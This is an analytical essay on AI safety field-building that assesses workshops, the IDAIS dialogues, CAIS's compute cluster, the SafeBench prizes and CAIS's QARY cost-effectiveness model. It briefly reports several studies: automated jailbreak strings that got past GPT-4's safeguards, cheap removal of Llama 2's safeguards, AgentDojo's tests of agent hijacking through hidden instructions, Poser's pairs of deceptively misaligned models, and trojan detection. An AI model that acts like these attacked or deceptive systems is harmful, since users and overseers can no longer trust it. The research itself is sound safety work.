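One method is to run some of the same inputs through the tested model again and compare the outputs. However, chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so an honest company could fail the check. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem. Another method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the model. Producing these proofs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois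 described how researchers had narrowed the gap over the previous two years.

Seven of the eleven listed speakers worked at universities. Specialised workshops may therefore be a better way to involve academics from neighbouring fields than the Alignment Workshops, which now serve mainly insiders.

The organisers published recordings of the talks and a written summary, but apparently no joint paper. They also offered research grants with a quick decision and a deadline of 8 June, about three weeks after the workshop. For a professor who has just found an interesting question, a grant is probably more useful than co-authorship. The grants could also be a better measure of success than a joint paper, if the organisers reported how many went to people new to the subject and what the recipients did with the money. The organisers do not seem to have reported this yet.

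Some of that research would have happened without the workshop. Academics were already publishing on most of the methods, and Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. Commercial demand could also have led a cryptographer to this problem.

### Cambridge AI Research Directions, September 2026

FAR.AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative scheduled the Cambridge AI Research Directions workshop for 28 September 2026 to help academics from Harvard, MIT and other universities find an open problem to work on. Because it didn't start from a set research question, it resembled the first Alignment Workshop more than the meeting of hardware specialists.

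According to *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, the organisers also wanted to connect AI safety with economics and political science, encourage mentoring, and make the event a recurring forum. They did not promise a paper, so new collaborations and student projects would be a better measure of its success. These take months to appear, and no results seem to be public yet.

The local focus makes sense because a student who meets a possible supervisor at an international workshop may wait months to see them again, while two people from Harvard and MIT can meet the following week. But Cambridge also has many people already interested in AI safety, and they are the most likely to apply. Unless the organisers recruited well beyond this group, the workshop may mainly have helped people already on their way into the field.

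### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior scientists from China and the West together in private to agree on a public statement. Bengio and Russell started the series in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, began as a project of FAR.AI and is now independent.

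The participants have met five times, and their statements have become more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, they called for "red lines", limits that AI development should not cross (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). That September, they spent three days in Venice discussing how to enforce these limits (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). Their July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with misaligned AI.

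The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement called on countries to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. It warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of a nation state's cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

These meetings are a poor test of whether outreach changes minds, because the people who started them were already worried about AI risk. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang founded the series and were all still taking part in London. IDAIS lists Yao as a signatory of each of the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the second and third.

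The meetings still probably caused the statements. Scientists from rival countries can share a general worry but disagree about what governments should do, and they had to settle on wording they could all sign. A statement signed by both Chinese and Western scientists also makes it harder for officials on either side to argue that only the other side's scientists care about safety.

It is much less clear whether the statements influenced governments. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Some people credit those conferences with helping to bring about arms control treaties. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so it is not a neutral source.

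In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. This came five months after the scientists' London statement, but no public evidence connects the two, and both governments had many other reasons to worry about AI incidents by then.

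### Why a paper is a misleading measure

A paper or a statement has some advantages over a feedback form as a measure of a workshop's success. Anyone can read it, and it has a date and names on it. Guests may also give good feedback to be polite to the organiser, but they are unlikely to write a 30-page paper for that reason.

However, the easiest way to get a joint paper is to invite people who already agree. Seventeen sceptics in Berkeley would probably not have produced one within weeks, even if several had left with new doubts about their position. Funders who judge workshops by their papers therefore give organisers a reason to avoid the people whose minds a meeting could change. This is mainly a problem when the goal is to bring new researchers into AI safety, rather than to develop an idea, which the hardware report suggests a workshop can do with the right specialists. A professor's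 next few papers are better evidence of recruitment than the paper the workshop was designed to produce.

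## The Center for AI Safety's support for academic researchers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has offered researchers free computing, prizes and venues for presenting papers if they work on problems it considers important for safety. It has mostly done this without trying to persuade each one in conversation that AI is dangerous. A professor can take up one of these problems because it will make a good paper, and may or may not later share CAIS's worries. Arkose's callers, by contrast, explained the risk to newcomers first and then looked for a suitable project.

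### Pragmatic AI Safety

The strategy comes from Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of posts that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote in 2022. Hendrycks, now the director of CAIS, was finishing a PhD at Berkeley, and Woodside, a Yale undergraduate, was on leave to work with him. Vael Gates, who had interviewed the 97 AI researchers that winter, gave feedback on the series.

Hendrycks and Woodside thought machine learning researchers were unusually good at improving anything they could measure. For years, researchers competed to classify photographs in a collection called ImageNet more accurately. Few of them cared much about labelling pictures, but techniques they invented for this also worked on speech and text. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted the same process for safety. Someone would turn a distant goal, such as honest AI, into a small problem with a score, and the whole field could then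 compete to raise it.

They doubted that arguing with leading researchers or paying them would get them to switch. Many had stayed at universities when companies would have paid more, so money evidently wasn't their main motive. These researchers also tended to dismiss warnings from anyone who had contributed little to the field. An interesting, well-defined problem was more likely to attract them, which is close to what Gates and Hobbhahn learned from their conversations.

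Hendrycks and Woodside also expected a community of researchers to outlast any particular technique. Deep learning had made most earlier methods in computer vision obsolete within a few years. Someone worried about AI in 2009 could hardly have invented a safety method that still worked in 2022, but they could have drawn more people into the subject. Some of those people would have become professors and trained students. This argument assumes there is time for careers to develop.

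The list of problems already existed. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, described four that they considered ready for research:

- Robustness means that a system keeps working under attack or in unusual conditions.
- Monitoring means detecting hazards, such as hidden behaviour in a model.
- Alignment means steering what a system tries to do.
- Systemic safety covers hazards in how people deploy AI, and includes using machine learning to defend computer networks.

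The paper was written for academics and omitted most of the case about existential risk. In the fifth post of the series, Hendrycks and Woodside explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of it, then gave the existential-risk reasons for many of the same problems. Both versions were public, but a professor who had read only the paper would not have known Hendrycks's main reason for choosing the problems, and might have found it harder to judge which variations on them were worth pursuing.

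### Free computing

CAIS runs a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs and has staff who help researchers use it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*. The cluster is about 1/400 the size of the ones companies use to train leading models, but academics can use it to test, attack and retrain existing models.

For example, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and others used the cluster to search automatically for strings of characters that make a chatbot answer requests it is meant to refuse. This kind of search requires running a medium-sized model many times, but not training a new one. They developed the strings on open models, whose inner workings they could inspect, and found that the same strings got past GPT-4's safeguards. The New York Times covered the result.

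Applicants had to propose a project on machine learning safety, and CAIS referred them to *Unsolved Problems* for suitable topics. They could propose other topics if they explained how the work would affect safety. Anyone could apply, but the form was primarily for professors because capacity was limited, according to CAIS's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) reports that by the end of 2024 the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, which other papers had cited more than 4,000 times. Seventy-seven of the papers came out in 2024. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour for an A100, a year's use of the whole cluster would have been worth about $3.4 million, or $44,000 for each of that year's papers, a sum few PhD students could spend on one project.

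Nine of the 16 professors CAIS lists as examples of those it supports are assistant professors. In the United States, an assistant professor usually has about six years to publish enough to earn a permanent post, so free computing is more useful to them than to an established colleague with large grants. They also have most of their careers and students ahead of them, so if the cluster did change anyone's research direction, the benefit could last for decades.

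### Prizes for benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare AI systems. Building one takes months, and the people who later use it to improve their systems may get more of the credit. CAIS tried to make this work more attractive with SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that also funds AI safety research, paid for the competition.

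The SafeBench competition opened on 25 March 2024 and closed eleven months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* (2024). It attracted nearly 100 submissions. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its results were to measure. They awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

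The winners included tests that people outside universities needed. Cybench, which won a first prize, gives a model 40 professional-level hacking exercises. Anthropic and the British and American government AI safety institutes had already used it to evaluate leading models. A higher score means the model is better at hacking, so Cybench is useful as a warning, not as a target for developers. Poser, which won a second prize, consists of 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model consistently behaves well and the other is deceptively misaligned, and researchers try to tell them apart using only their internals.

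The money probably didn't cause much of this work. With nearly 100 submissions, the prizes averaged about $2,500 per entry, split among its authors, which is very little for months of skilled work. Researchers who had already built a benchmark had almost nothing to lose by entering. AgentDojo, another first-prize winner, tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the emails or web pages it reads. The company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich had released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that December, before the competition closed, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition*.

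The prizes may still have helped indirectly. A $50,000 award looks good in a job application, and it shows PhD students that somebody values safety benchmarks. The smaller contests CAIS ran in 2022 probably had more effect on researchers' choice of subject, because the organisers set the problem and nobody could enter a finished project from another field. In one of them, at NeurIPS, competitors had to detect functions deliberately hidden in neural networks.

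### Workshops, socials and the philosophy fellowship

Big machine learning conferences host dozens of workshops, where researchers present work on a particular subject. Unlike FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops, these have an open call for papers. CAIS ran one on the safety of AI agents at NeurIPS in December 2024, received 51 submissions and accepted 34. In *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*, Pan, Lee and colleagues list themselves as the organisers of what was almost certainly the same workshop.

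The workshop accepted two-thirds of submissions, compared with about a quarter at the main conference a year later, so it gave newcomers a fairly easy way to present a safety paper. But Hendrycks and Woodside themselves had written that papers published only at workshops had little influence. A workshop paper can help a student get useful comments and meet collaborators, but it won't do much to help a professor get promoted.

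Socials, which are evening gatherings open to anyone registered for the conference, require even less of people. In July 2025 CAIS hosted one with a panel on whether models that reason and pursue goals are harder to make safe, according to ICML's *AI Safety Social*. The panel included Anca Dragan, who had spoken at two of FAR.AI's workshops, and Aditi Raghunathan. Both had co-written papers that used the cluster. That December CAIS and the UK AI Security Institute organised a half-hour panel on AI agents, followed by snacks and conversation, according to NeurIPS (2025).

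Attendance figures are rough. CAIS estimated that its socials at ICML and ICLR in 2024 drew more than 200 researchers. Tamirisa and Bharathi organised a similar evening at ICLR in April 2025, and *ML Safety Social* puts attendance at their earlier events at 150 to 300. Those events were almost certainly part of the same series, since the description opens with the same sentence as CAIS's description of its December panel. They invited people "currently working on or interested in safety-related topics", which suggests that few sceptics came. A curious student could still find a collaborator there, and an evening with drinks costs very little. CAIS has estimated the value of such events in its cost-effectiveness model.

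The philosophy fellowship involved by far the most personal contact. Philosophers spent seven months researching the risks of advanced AI and its implications for society, which is long enough to learn a subject and write a paper on it. The fellowship gave them time and colleagues, since they didn't need GPUs or a place at a machine learning conference. But philosophers seldom supervise machine learning students, so even a very successful fellowship would have done little to change what machine learning groups work on.

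| Support | What the researcher gets | Who can take part | Personal contact | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster | free use of GPUs | mainly professors, by application | help from support staff | new outside users need a Schmidt Sciences grant |
| SafeBench | $20,000 or $50,000 for winners | open entry | none needed | ended in April 2025 |
| NeurIPS workshop | a place to present a paper | open call, with review | a day with other researchers | last known in December 2024 |
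| Conference socials | a panel, snacks and company | anyone at the conference | informal conversation | last known in December 2025 |
| Philosophy fellowship | seven months of research | selected philosophers | sustained | ended |

### Narrower support since 2025

CAIS's support for academics shrank in 2025, though it had expected that year to be its most productive yet. By April 2025 it had stopped taking general applications for the cluster. It later accepted new outside users only if they had a grant from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety research. CAIS does not seem to have published newer totals for the cluster since the count of 109 papers.

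This rule made the cluster much less useful for recruitment. A professor with an AI safety grant has already chosen the subject, so free computing may only make their research better or faster. The cluster no longer gives a computer vision specialist a reason to try a safety project for the first time. The restriction was probably sensible for a cluster with more applicants than GPUs, and it saved CAIS from assessing proposals that Schmidt Sciences had already assessed.

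The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* listed the philosophy fellowship as a past project. In December 2025 it still listed SafeBench as active, eight months after the winners got their prizes, so its list of active projects doesn't reliably show what was running. Nobody seems to have announced a second round of SafeBench. Judging by the programme from ICML (2026), none of the 12 socials at the July 2026 conference was a general evening on AI safety, although one on cooperation between AI agents included safety among its subjects. CAIS did co-organise the closed workshop on verifying AI development in May 2026. Its contact with academics seems to have moved from open events towards small groups of specialists.

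### Did anyone change direction?

The figures of 350 researchers and 109 papers measure how much people used the cluster. They don't show whether it led any researchers to start working on AI safety, or to write papers they wouldn't have written using other machines.

Some users were clearly insiders. CAIS's page lists about 50 papers that used the cluster. Hendrycks is an author of eight, and Owain Evans, who had worked on AI safety for years, is an author of four. Supporting good safety researchers is worthwhile, but it is different from getting new researchers interested in safety.

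Other papers come from people outside the field, though it is hard to tell whether the cluster changed their research. David Wagner, a computer security professor at Berkeley, co-wrote six of the listed papers. One uses machine learning to detect malicious Android apps, and another provides a dataset of flawed source code. Both fit under systemic safety in the 2021 list of problems, but a computer security group would probably publish such papers anyway. A broad list of topics suits academics who want to stay close to their expertise, but it also makes it easy to relabel existing work as safety research.

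Some work would have been affordable without CAIS. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues used the cluster to show that a few hundred dollars was enough to remove the safeguards from Llama 2, a model Meta had released openly. Their finding came up at a US Senate forum on AI, so it was unusually influential for a short paper. At that price, they could probably have found the money elsewhere, but free access may have saved them time or let them try versions that failed.

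The citation count is even weaker evidence that researchers changed their agendas. The 109 papers average about 37 citations each, but citations in machine learning are extremely uneven, so one or two very successful papers could account for much of the 4,000. Hendrycks and Woodside calculated that the top 1% of papers published at leading conferences in 2016 had received more than half of all the citations. Many people probably cited the attack on GPT-4 because they wanted to break or protect chatbots, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk.

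The totals also overlap with those of other programmes. Brad Knox, who praised both Arkose and FAR.AI, co-wrote one of the papers that used the cluster.

The professors' publications would be a better test, as they would for FAR.AI's guests. Someone could count the safety papers that each professor wrote without the cluster, before and after first using it, and do the same for similar professors who never had access. If a professor kept working on safety using computers outside the cluster, that would be good evidence of a lasting change.

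### Academic incentives

Academics need to publish, and small problems with a clear metric produce papers fastest. A professor who takes up safety in order to publish may choose the problems that are easiest to measure and leave the harder, vaguer ones to others. A reader of Pragmatic AI Safety who had left academia for industry complained of having worked with professors who mainly wanted their names on papers in fancy journals.

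Hendrycks and Woodside knew about most of these problems. They wrote that reviewers favour needlessly complicated methods, that researchers often prefer interesting problems to useful ones, and that a research trend can last for years before anyone notices it has led nowhere. They also warned that safety research can drift from its purpose when the people doing it don't share the original concern.

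They proposed dividing the labour. Nearly all research uses simplified problems, they argued, so it matters most who chooses them. They wanted people who worry about catastrophe to write the lists of topics, design the benchmarks and give out the grants, so that the wider field could use its strengths to work on the problems they set. They also wanted every safety paper to show by measurement that its method did not simply make AI more capable. Academics wouldn't have to cover everything, since other researchers could work on problems that are hard to score.

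The history of robustness research casts some doubt on this answer. Robustness was the first of the four problems in the 2021 paper, it has clear scores, and many academics worked on it. Yet Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, warned in his Vienna talk that this work had achieved little. The problem may just be very hard, but researchers who are rewarded for each small gain in a score also have little reason to ask whether their approach can work at all.

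CAIS's own research found a similar weakness in safety benchmarks. Its 2024 paper on "safetywashing" reported that models' scores on most benchmarks, including many meant to measure safety, correlate closely with their general ability and the computing power used to train them. Researchers can therefore report progress on safety when they have only built or tested a more capable model. This supports the critics, since it is what one would expect from people who need a good number for a paper. But it also gives some support to the strategy, because CAIS checked the benchmarks with ordinary measurements and NeurIPS accepted the paper. Benchmark builders can now apply the same test to their own work.

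Interpretability shows that funders can change what academics study, though not always in the direction CAIS would like. Much therefore depends on whether funders choose well. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some language researchers into the subject, and Transformer quotes their explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. CAIS's cluster still supported several interpretability papers from David Bau's group at Northeastern University.

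### Has AI safety cut itself off from universities?

Transformer's article, from late 2025, argued that people worried about existential risk had lost useful criticism by forming a separate community with its own training programmes, funders and online forums. One funder, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and the article's publication. If a few funders and their friends decide which ideas are promising, a mistake can spread widely before an outsider points it out. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored the field's main conferences and reinvented existing methods.

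David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at conferences. Some already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, some didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and others were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because researchers who talk only to their colleagues rarely discover mistakes that the whole group has missed.

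Academia's slowness is a better reason for staying away. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the leading models have changed. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, said people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to spend writing. A strategy that depends on today's students becoming professors is far too slow for them.

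Peer review is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. Hendrycks and Woodside describe a 2014 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers, a tenth of all submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other had accepted. Random decisions would have produced about 78%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Hendrycks and Woodside still wanted young researchers to go through peer review, because anonymous reviewers will point out problems that colleagues are too polite to mention.

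The claim that the field has cut itself off is partly out of date, because safety's share of papers at the main conferences has grown quickly. Saphra says academia has no shortage of students who want to work on the subject. But the separation still seems real for particular subjects and groups. AI control has very few conference papers, and Summerfield criticized research on scheming as recently as March 2026. Outside criticism would be especially useful on these subjects, and academics have the least help getting started on them. Prizes or computing time for professors willing to check the best-known results on scheming would probably do more good now than another general invitation to work on safety.

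## The Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model

CAIS commissioned a model to estimate how much safety research prizes, workshops and evening socials each produce per dollar. The model came out in July 2023 as *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. It seems to be the only published model of outreach to machine learning professionals.

The modellers looked at three events at the NeurIPS conference: a social, a workshop and a prize contest called the Trojan Detection Challenge. The paper *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) describes trojans as hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an AI system, where it lies dormant until something activates it. The modellers called their inputs "first-pass guesses" and wanted the results to inform decisions without settling them. CAIS staff adjusted many of the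 inputs, and some of the programmes were CAIS's own.

### The quality-adjusted research year

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, or 2,000 hours, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attacks. Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less than one QARY. For each participant, the modellers calculate:

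QARYs = role weight × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up the participant's research over the 60 years after the event. Labour is the share of a full working year that goes into research. Relevance is 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for trojans, 100 for the subjects CAIS valued most, and 0 for research it thought had little to do with safety. Ability is 1 for everyone at these events, because none of the events selected participants by talent. The model estimates an event's benefit as the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

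In the model, an hour of a scientist's work has a role weight of 1, a professor's 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's 0.1. The modellers expect a PhD student's weight to rise to about 0.67 after graduation, since some graduates become scientists and a few become professors. One of the modellers defended the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students by pointing out that scientists' jobs are very selective and that scientists have many more citations.

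The weight of 10 for professors is harder to justify. Under the model's weights, six PhD students count as only 0.6 of a scientist while they study, so a professor's current group can't explain a weight of 10. The weight may reflect the students' later careers, or a professor's influence on what the field takes seriously. If it reflects the students' careers, the model could count some research twice, because PhD students who attend the same event also get credit for the research they will do after graduating.

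A QARY also measures labour, whether or not the research succeeds. Carlini says that much of the work on robustness, the model's standard subject, did not succeed.

### From a simple example to the NeurIPS social

The modellers start with an imaginary programme that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers. Everyone has a role weight and ability of 1 and works at full productivity for 60 years. The programme gives each researcher a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety, so the average relevance of their research rises by 0.01. Each person therefore contributes 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs and the group contributes 60, which is 600 QARYs per $1 million.

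They then replace these simple assumptions one at a time with estimates for the real events. The table gives the result after each step, in QARYs per $1 million.

| Estimates added | Social | Workshop | Prize contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and number of people | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Role weights | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
| Relevance of research | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

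For the social, the first step raises the figure from 600 to 34,000 only because the event was so cheap. It cost $5,200 for about 300 people, or roughly $17 each, compared with $1,000 each in the simple example. The organisers did not have to pay for travel because the guests were already in the city for NeurIPS.

The role weights then more than double the result, because the average attendee counts as about 2.3 scientists. An average that high requires 14% to 22% of the guests to be professors. About 15% of Gates's interviewees were professors, so that range is believable, if a little high for an informal evening.

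The third step multiplies the figure by five, because the modellers put the social's relevance gain at about 0.051, compared with 0.01 in the simple example. They assume that the average relevance of attendees' research rose from about 0.206 before the social to 0.257 after it, and that the increase lasts.

The last step divides the result by almost 14, mainly because the modellers value research 20% less for each year it lies in the future. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about four and a half years of work done today. The step also accounts for the chance that participants leave AI research and for the years when they are less productive.

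Multiplying a role weight of 2.3 by a relevance gain of 0.051 and about 4.4 effective years gives about half a QARY per attendee. Three hundred attendees then produce 150 QARYs for $5,200, or about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

### The workshop, the prize and a scientist's salary

The workshop produced an estimated 360 QARYs, more than twice as many as the social, but cost $110,000, most of it prize money. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) announced $100,000 in prizes for papers, half of it for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk. The modellers estimated that the workshop would still produce 250 QARYs with $75,000 less in prizes. The last $75,000 therefore added about 110 QARYs, or roughly 1,500 per $1 million, compared with 7,000 per $1 million for the cheaper workshop. On these estimates, organisers would produce more QARYs for the same money by cutting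 the prizes and holding more workshops.

The prize contest did worst of the three, partly because many of its entrants were engineers. The modellers gave engineers a role weight of 0.1 and did not expect them to change their research afterwards. The other entrants were already close to the subject: the modellers assumed that half of their research was on trojans and half was on subjects with a relevance of 0.1, for an average relevance of 5.05. They expected the contest to shift 2% of this research towards trojans, which would raise the average to about 5.15.

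The modellers also considered a hypothetical contest that was similar but focused on power aversion (getting AI systems to avoid seeking power), which CAIS gave a relevance of 100. Its estimated benefit was 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the original contest, despite offering $15,000 less in prize money. The difference comes almost entirely from CAIS's opinion of the two topics, not from anything about the entrants.

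For comparison, the modellers considered paying a research scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year. They assumed that this scientist was ten times as able as average and would otherwise have done irrelevant research. Multiplying ten for ability by ten for relevance gives 100 QARYs, which small deductions for timing and productivity reduce to 84, or 170 per $1 million. All three events were more cost-effective than this. Supporting an equally able PhD student for five years yielded only 35 QARYs per $1 million, because students' work has a low weight in the model.

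The assumption about ability favors direct funding, but the one about duration does not. In the model, attending a social for an evening changes people's research for the rest of their careers, while a year of full-time paid work on trojans has no effect on what the scientist does next, which seems backwards. If the scientist kept working on trojans after the grant ended, with funding from someone else, the benefit would be about five times as large, or about 850 per $1 million. That is more than the prize contest but still less than the workshop.

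The social's rate of 29,000 also wouldn't hold for $1 million of spending, because that would pay for about 190 such socials and NeurIPS meets only once a year. The modellers acknowledge that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes, and recommend running several kinds of programme with a large budget. Their estimate for the social is also fragile because its budget is so small. If labour cost somewhat more than they assumed, there might be nothing left for the event itself.

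The same method can roughly test the calls run by Arkose, which described itself as "promising" and "cost-effective" when it asked for money in 2025. At about $2,200 per person, each call would have to produce 0.37 QARYs to be as cost-effective as paying the scientist. A professor who does an extra month of research as relevant as adversarial robustness produces 0.83, while a PhD student who does the same produces less than 0.01. If every professor did that extra month after a call, nearly half of the calls would have to be with professors. If the research were on trojans, one professor in every twenty calls would be enough. Arkose's survey did not record what research people had brought forward, so the model can't show whether the calls were good value.

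### Where the relevance figures came from

The model depends most on how much attending an event changes people's research. The modellers asked people with direct experience of such events which subjects participants worked on and how the event might have changed this. They then adjusted the answers to be consistent with one another. In a footnote, they admit that this is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter".

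A commenter who had read the code was surprised that a social could be worth half a QARY per attendee, and wondered whether the modellers knew of a particularly valuable collaboration that had started there. They thought one line of the code assumed that 103 people each gained 0.2. This fits the published gain, since 103 × 0.2 divided by 400 attendees is 0.0515.

The same commenter noticed that the code used 400 attendees to calculate the average gain but then simulated a social with about 312. Whichever number is wrong, correcting it would raise the estimate by about 28%, which is a small change by the standards of this model. The definition of an attendee matters more. The modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, and their estimate of that number was very rough. Someone who left after six minutes would count as much as someone who stayed all evening.

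Half a QARY per attendee is easier to judge when converted into a number of people who change subject. The assumed gain in relevance totals about 15 points across 300 attendees. The total would be the same if one or two average attendees moved permanently from an irrelevant subject to trojans and the evening had no effect on anyone else.

One or two out of 300 is not absurd, but it is probably too high for a counterfactual effect. The 2022 social was for people "interested in or working on AI safety topics" (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022, *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*), so the guests most likely to move into safety afterwards were already considering it and might have done so anyway.

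It is also doubtful that the effect lasts a whole career. Most people who told Arkose that a call had sped them up estimated the gain at three months or less. If the social also brought people's research forward by only three months, its benefit would fall by about 95%, to roughly 1,600 QARYs per $1 million. It also seems reasonable to assume that only a tenth as many people changed subject, and with both corrections the social would be about as cost-effective as funding the scientist directly.

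Another reader asked the modellers how they had estimated the number of people the social and the workshop converted. They replied with the workshop as an example. Practitioners had estimated what about 107 papers would have covered without the workshop. They thought around 3% of the papers would have been on subjects with a relevance of 100, 30% on subjects with a relevance of 10, and another 30% on subjects with a relevance of 1. The reply gives an average of 3.41, but these shares give an average of more than 6, so either the description or the calculation is probably wrong, though the starting relevance matters less than the gain in relevance.

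The practitioners expected the workshop to lead to 0.05 extra papers with a relevance of 100, 0.25 extra papers with a relevance of 10, and about six less relevant papers, 30% of which would not have existed otherwise. Averaged over all 107 papers, this is a gain in relevance of about 0.09, which is within the range the modellers give for the long-term effects of these events. More than half of the gain comes from a one-in-twenty chance of a single paper with a relevance of 100. It is hard to see how anyone could know the chance was one in twenty rather than one in five or one in a hundred.

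The modellers also argued that the ranking of the events did not depend much on these guesses. They thought the shift in relevance varied only about twofold between events, while the cost per person varied about 20-fold. The reader was not convinced, because the ranking would change if workshops converted a hundred times as many people as socials, and the model does not rule that out. The reader also did not know why the practitioners believed what they did, and thought outsiders could learn little from the model beyond the practitioners' intuitions.

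This criticism is mostly right. In the modellers' own tests, switching between two plausible views about relevance could change an event's benefit by a factor of more than a thousand, which is larger than the factor of about 170 between the social and the scientist. The model is still useful for showing how much each guess matters, and it makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who doubts the result for the social can, for example, set the relevance gain to 0.005 and see how the result changes.

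The modellers said they were very open to the possibility that better methods would give quite different values. For future assessments, they want someone to compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. Such a comparison would replace the model's weakest input with a measurement. There seems to be no such study of these three events yet.

### Students or professionals

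A second post, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, applies the same method to four programmes for younger people: stipends for undergraduates doing safety research, a student group at a top university (a composite of several real ones), CAIS's former summer course for undergraduates, and the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high school students.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
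|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

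The figure for Atlas warrants particular caution because the model leaves out the fellowship's aims beyond technical safety research, and the fellowship's main organisers were too busy to check the inputs.

Much of the gap between students and professionals comes from the 20% discount. An undergraduate who goes on to a PhD won't finish it for about eight years, and by then a year of research counts for only a sixth as much as one today. The adjustments for time and productivity reduce the results for stipends and the summer course by a factor of about 50, compared with about 14 for the professional events. Stipends produce three times as many QARYs per dollar as the prize contest before those adjustments, but slightly fewer after them.

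The modellers based the discount on how new research fields grow, which is often exponentially at first. A person who joins a field when it has three researchers can therefore influence it far more than one who joins when it has 300. They thought that if mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, it might have had 20% more researchers by 2023. They considered even a 30% discount plausible.

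Other people think later research is worth more, because the most useful safety work may need more advanced models to study. Someone who thought research gained 20% in value with each year of waiting would value 0.23 of a research year in eight years' time as much as a full one today. That makes the future graduate's work about 26 times as valuable as it is at the modellers' rate. The modellers found that undergraduate stipends did best at very low discount rates.

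The modellers replied that researchers can already learn from existing language models, which show some deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks should remain useful even if AI systems change a lot. This was reasonable in 2023, and both sides have turned out partly right. Researchers found plenty to study in the models of the time, but the measurements of test awareness at the later Alignment Workshops required newer models.

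The discount can also change other estimates. Sam Holton, who had studied AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, assumed that it cost $30,000 to produce a new researcher who would do ten years of work, which gave 333 QARYs per $1 million. A reader pointed out that at a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only five years of research today, and that the CAIS model gives engineers very little weight. Holton lowered the estimate to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before people start work would halve that.

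### Shorter forecasts

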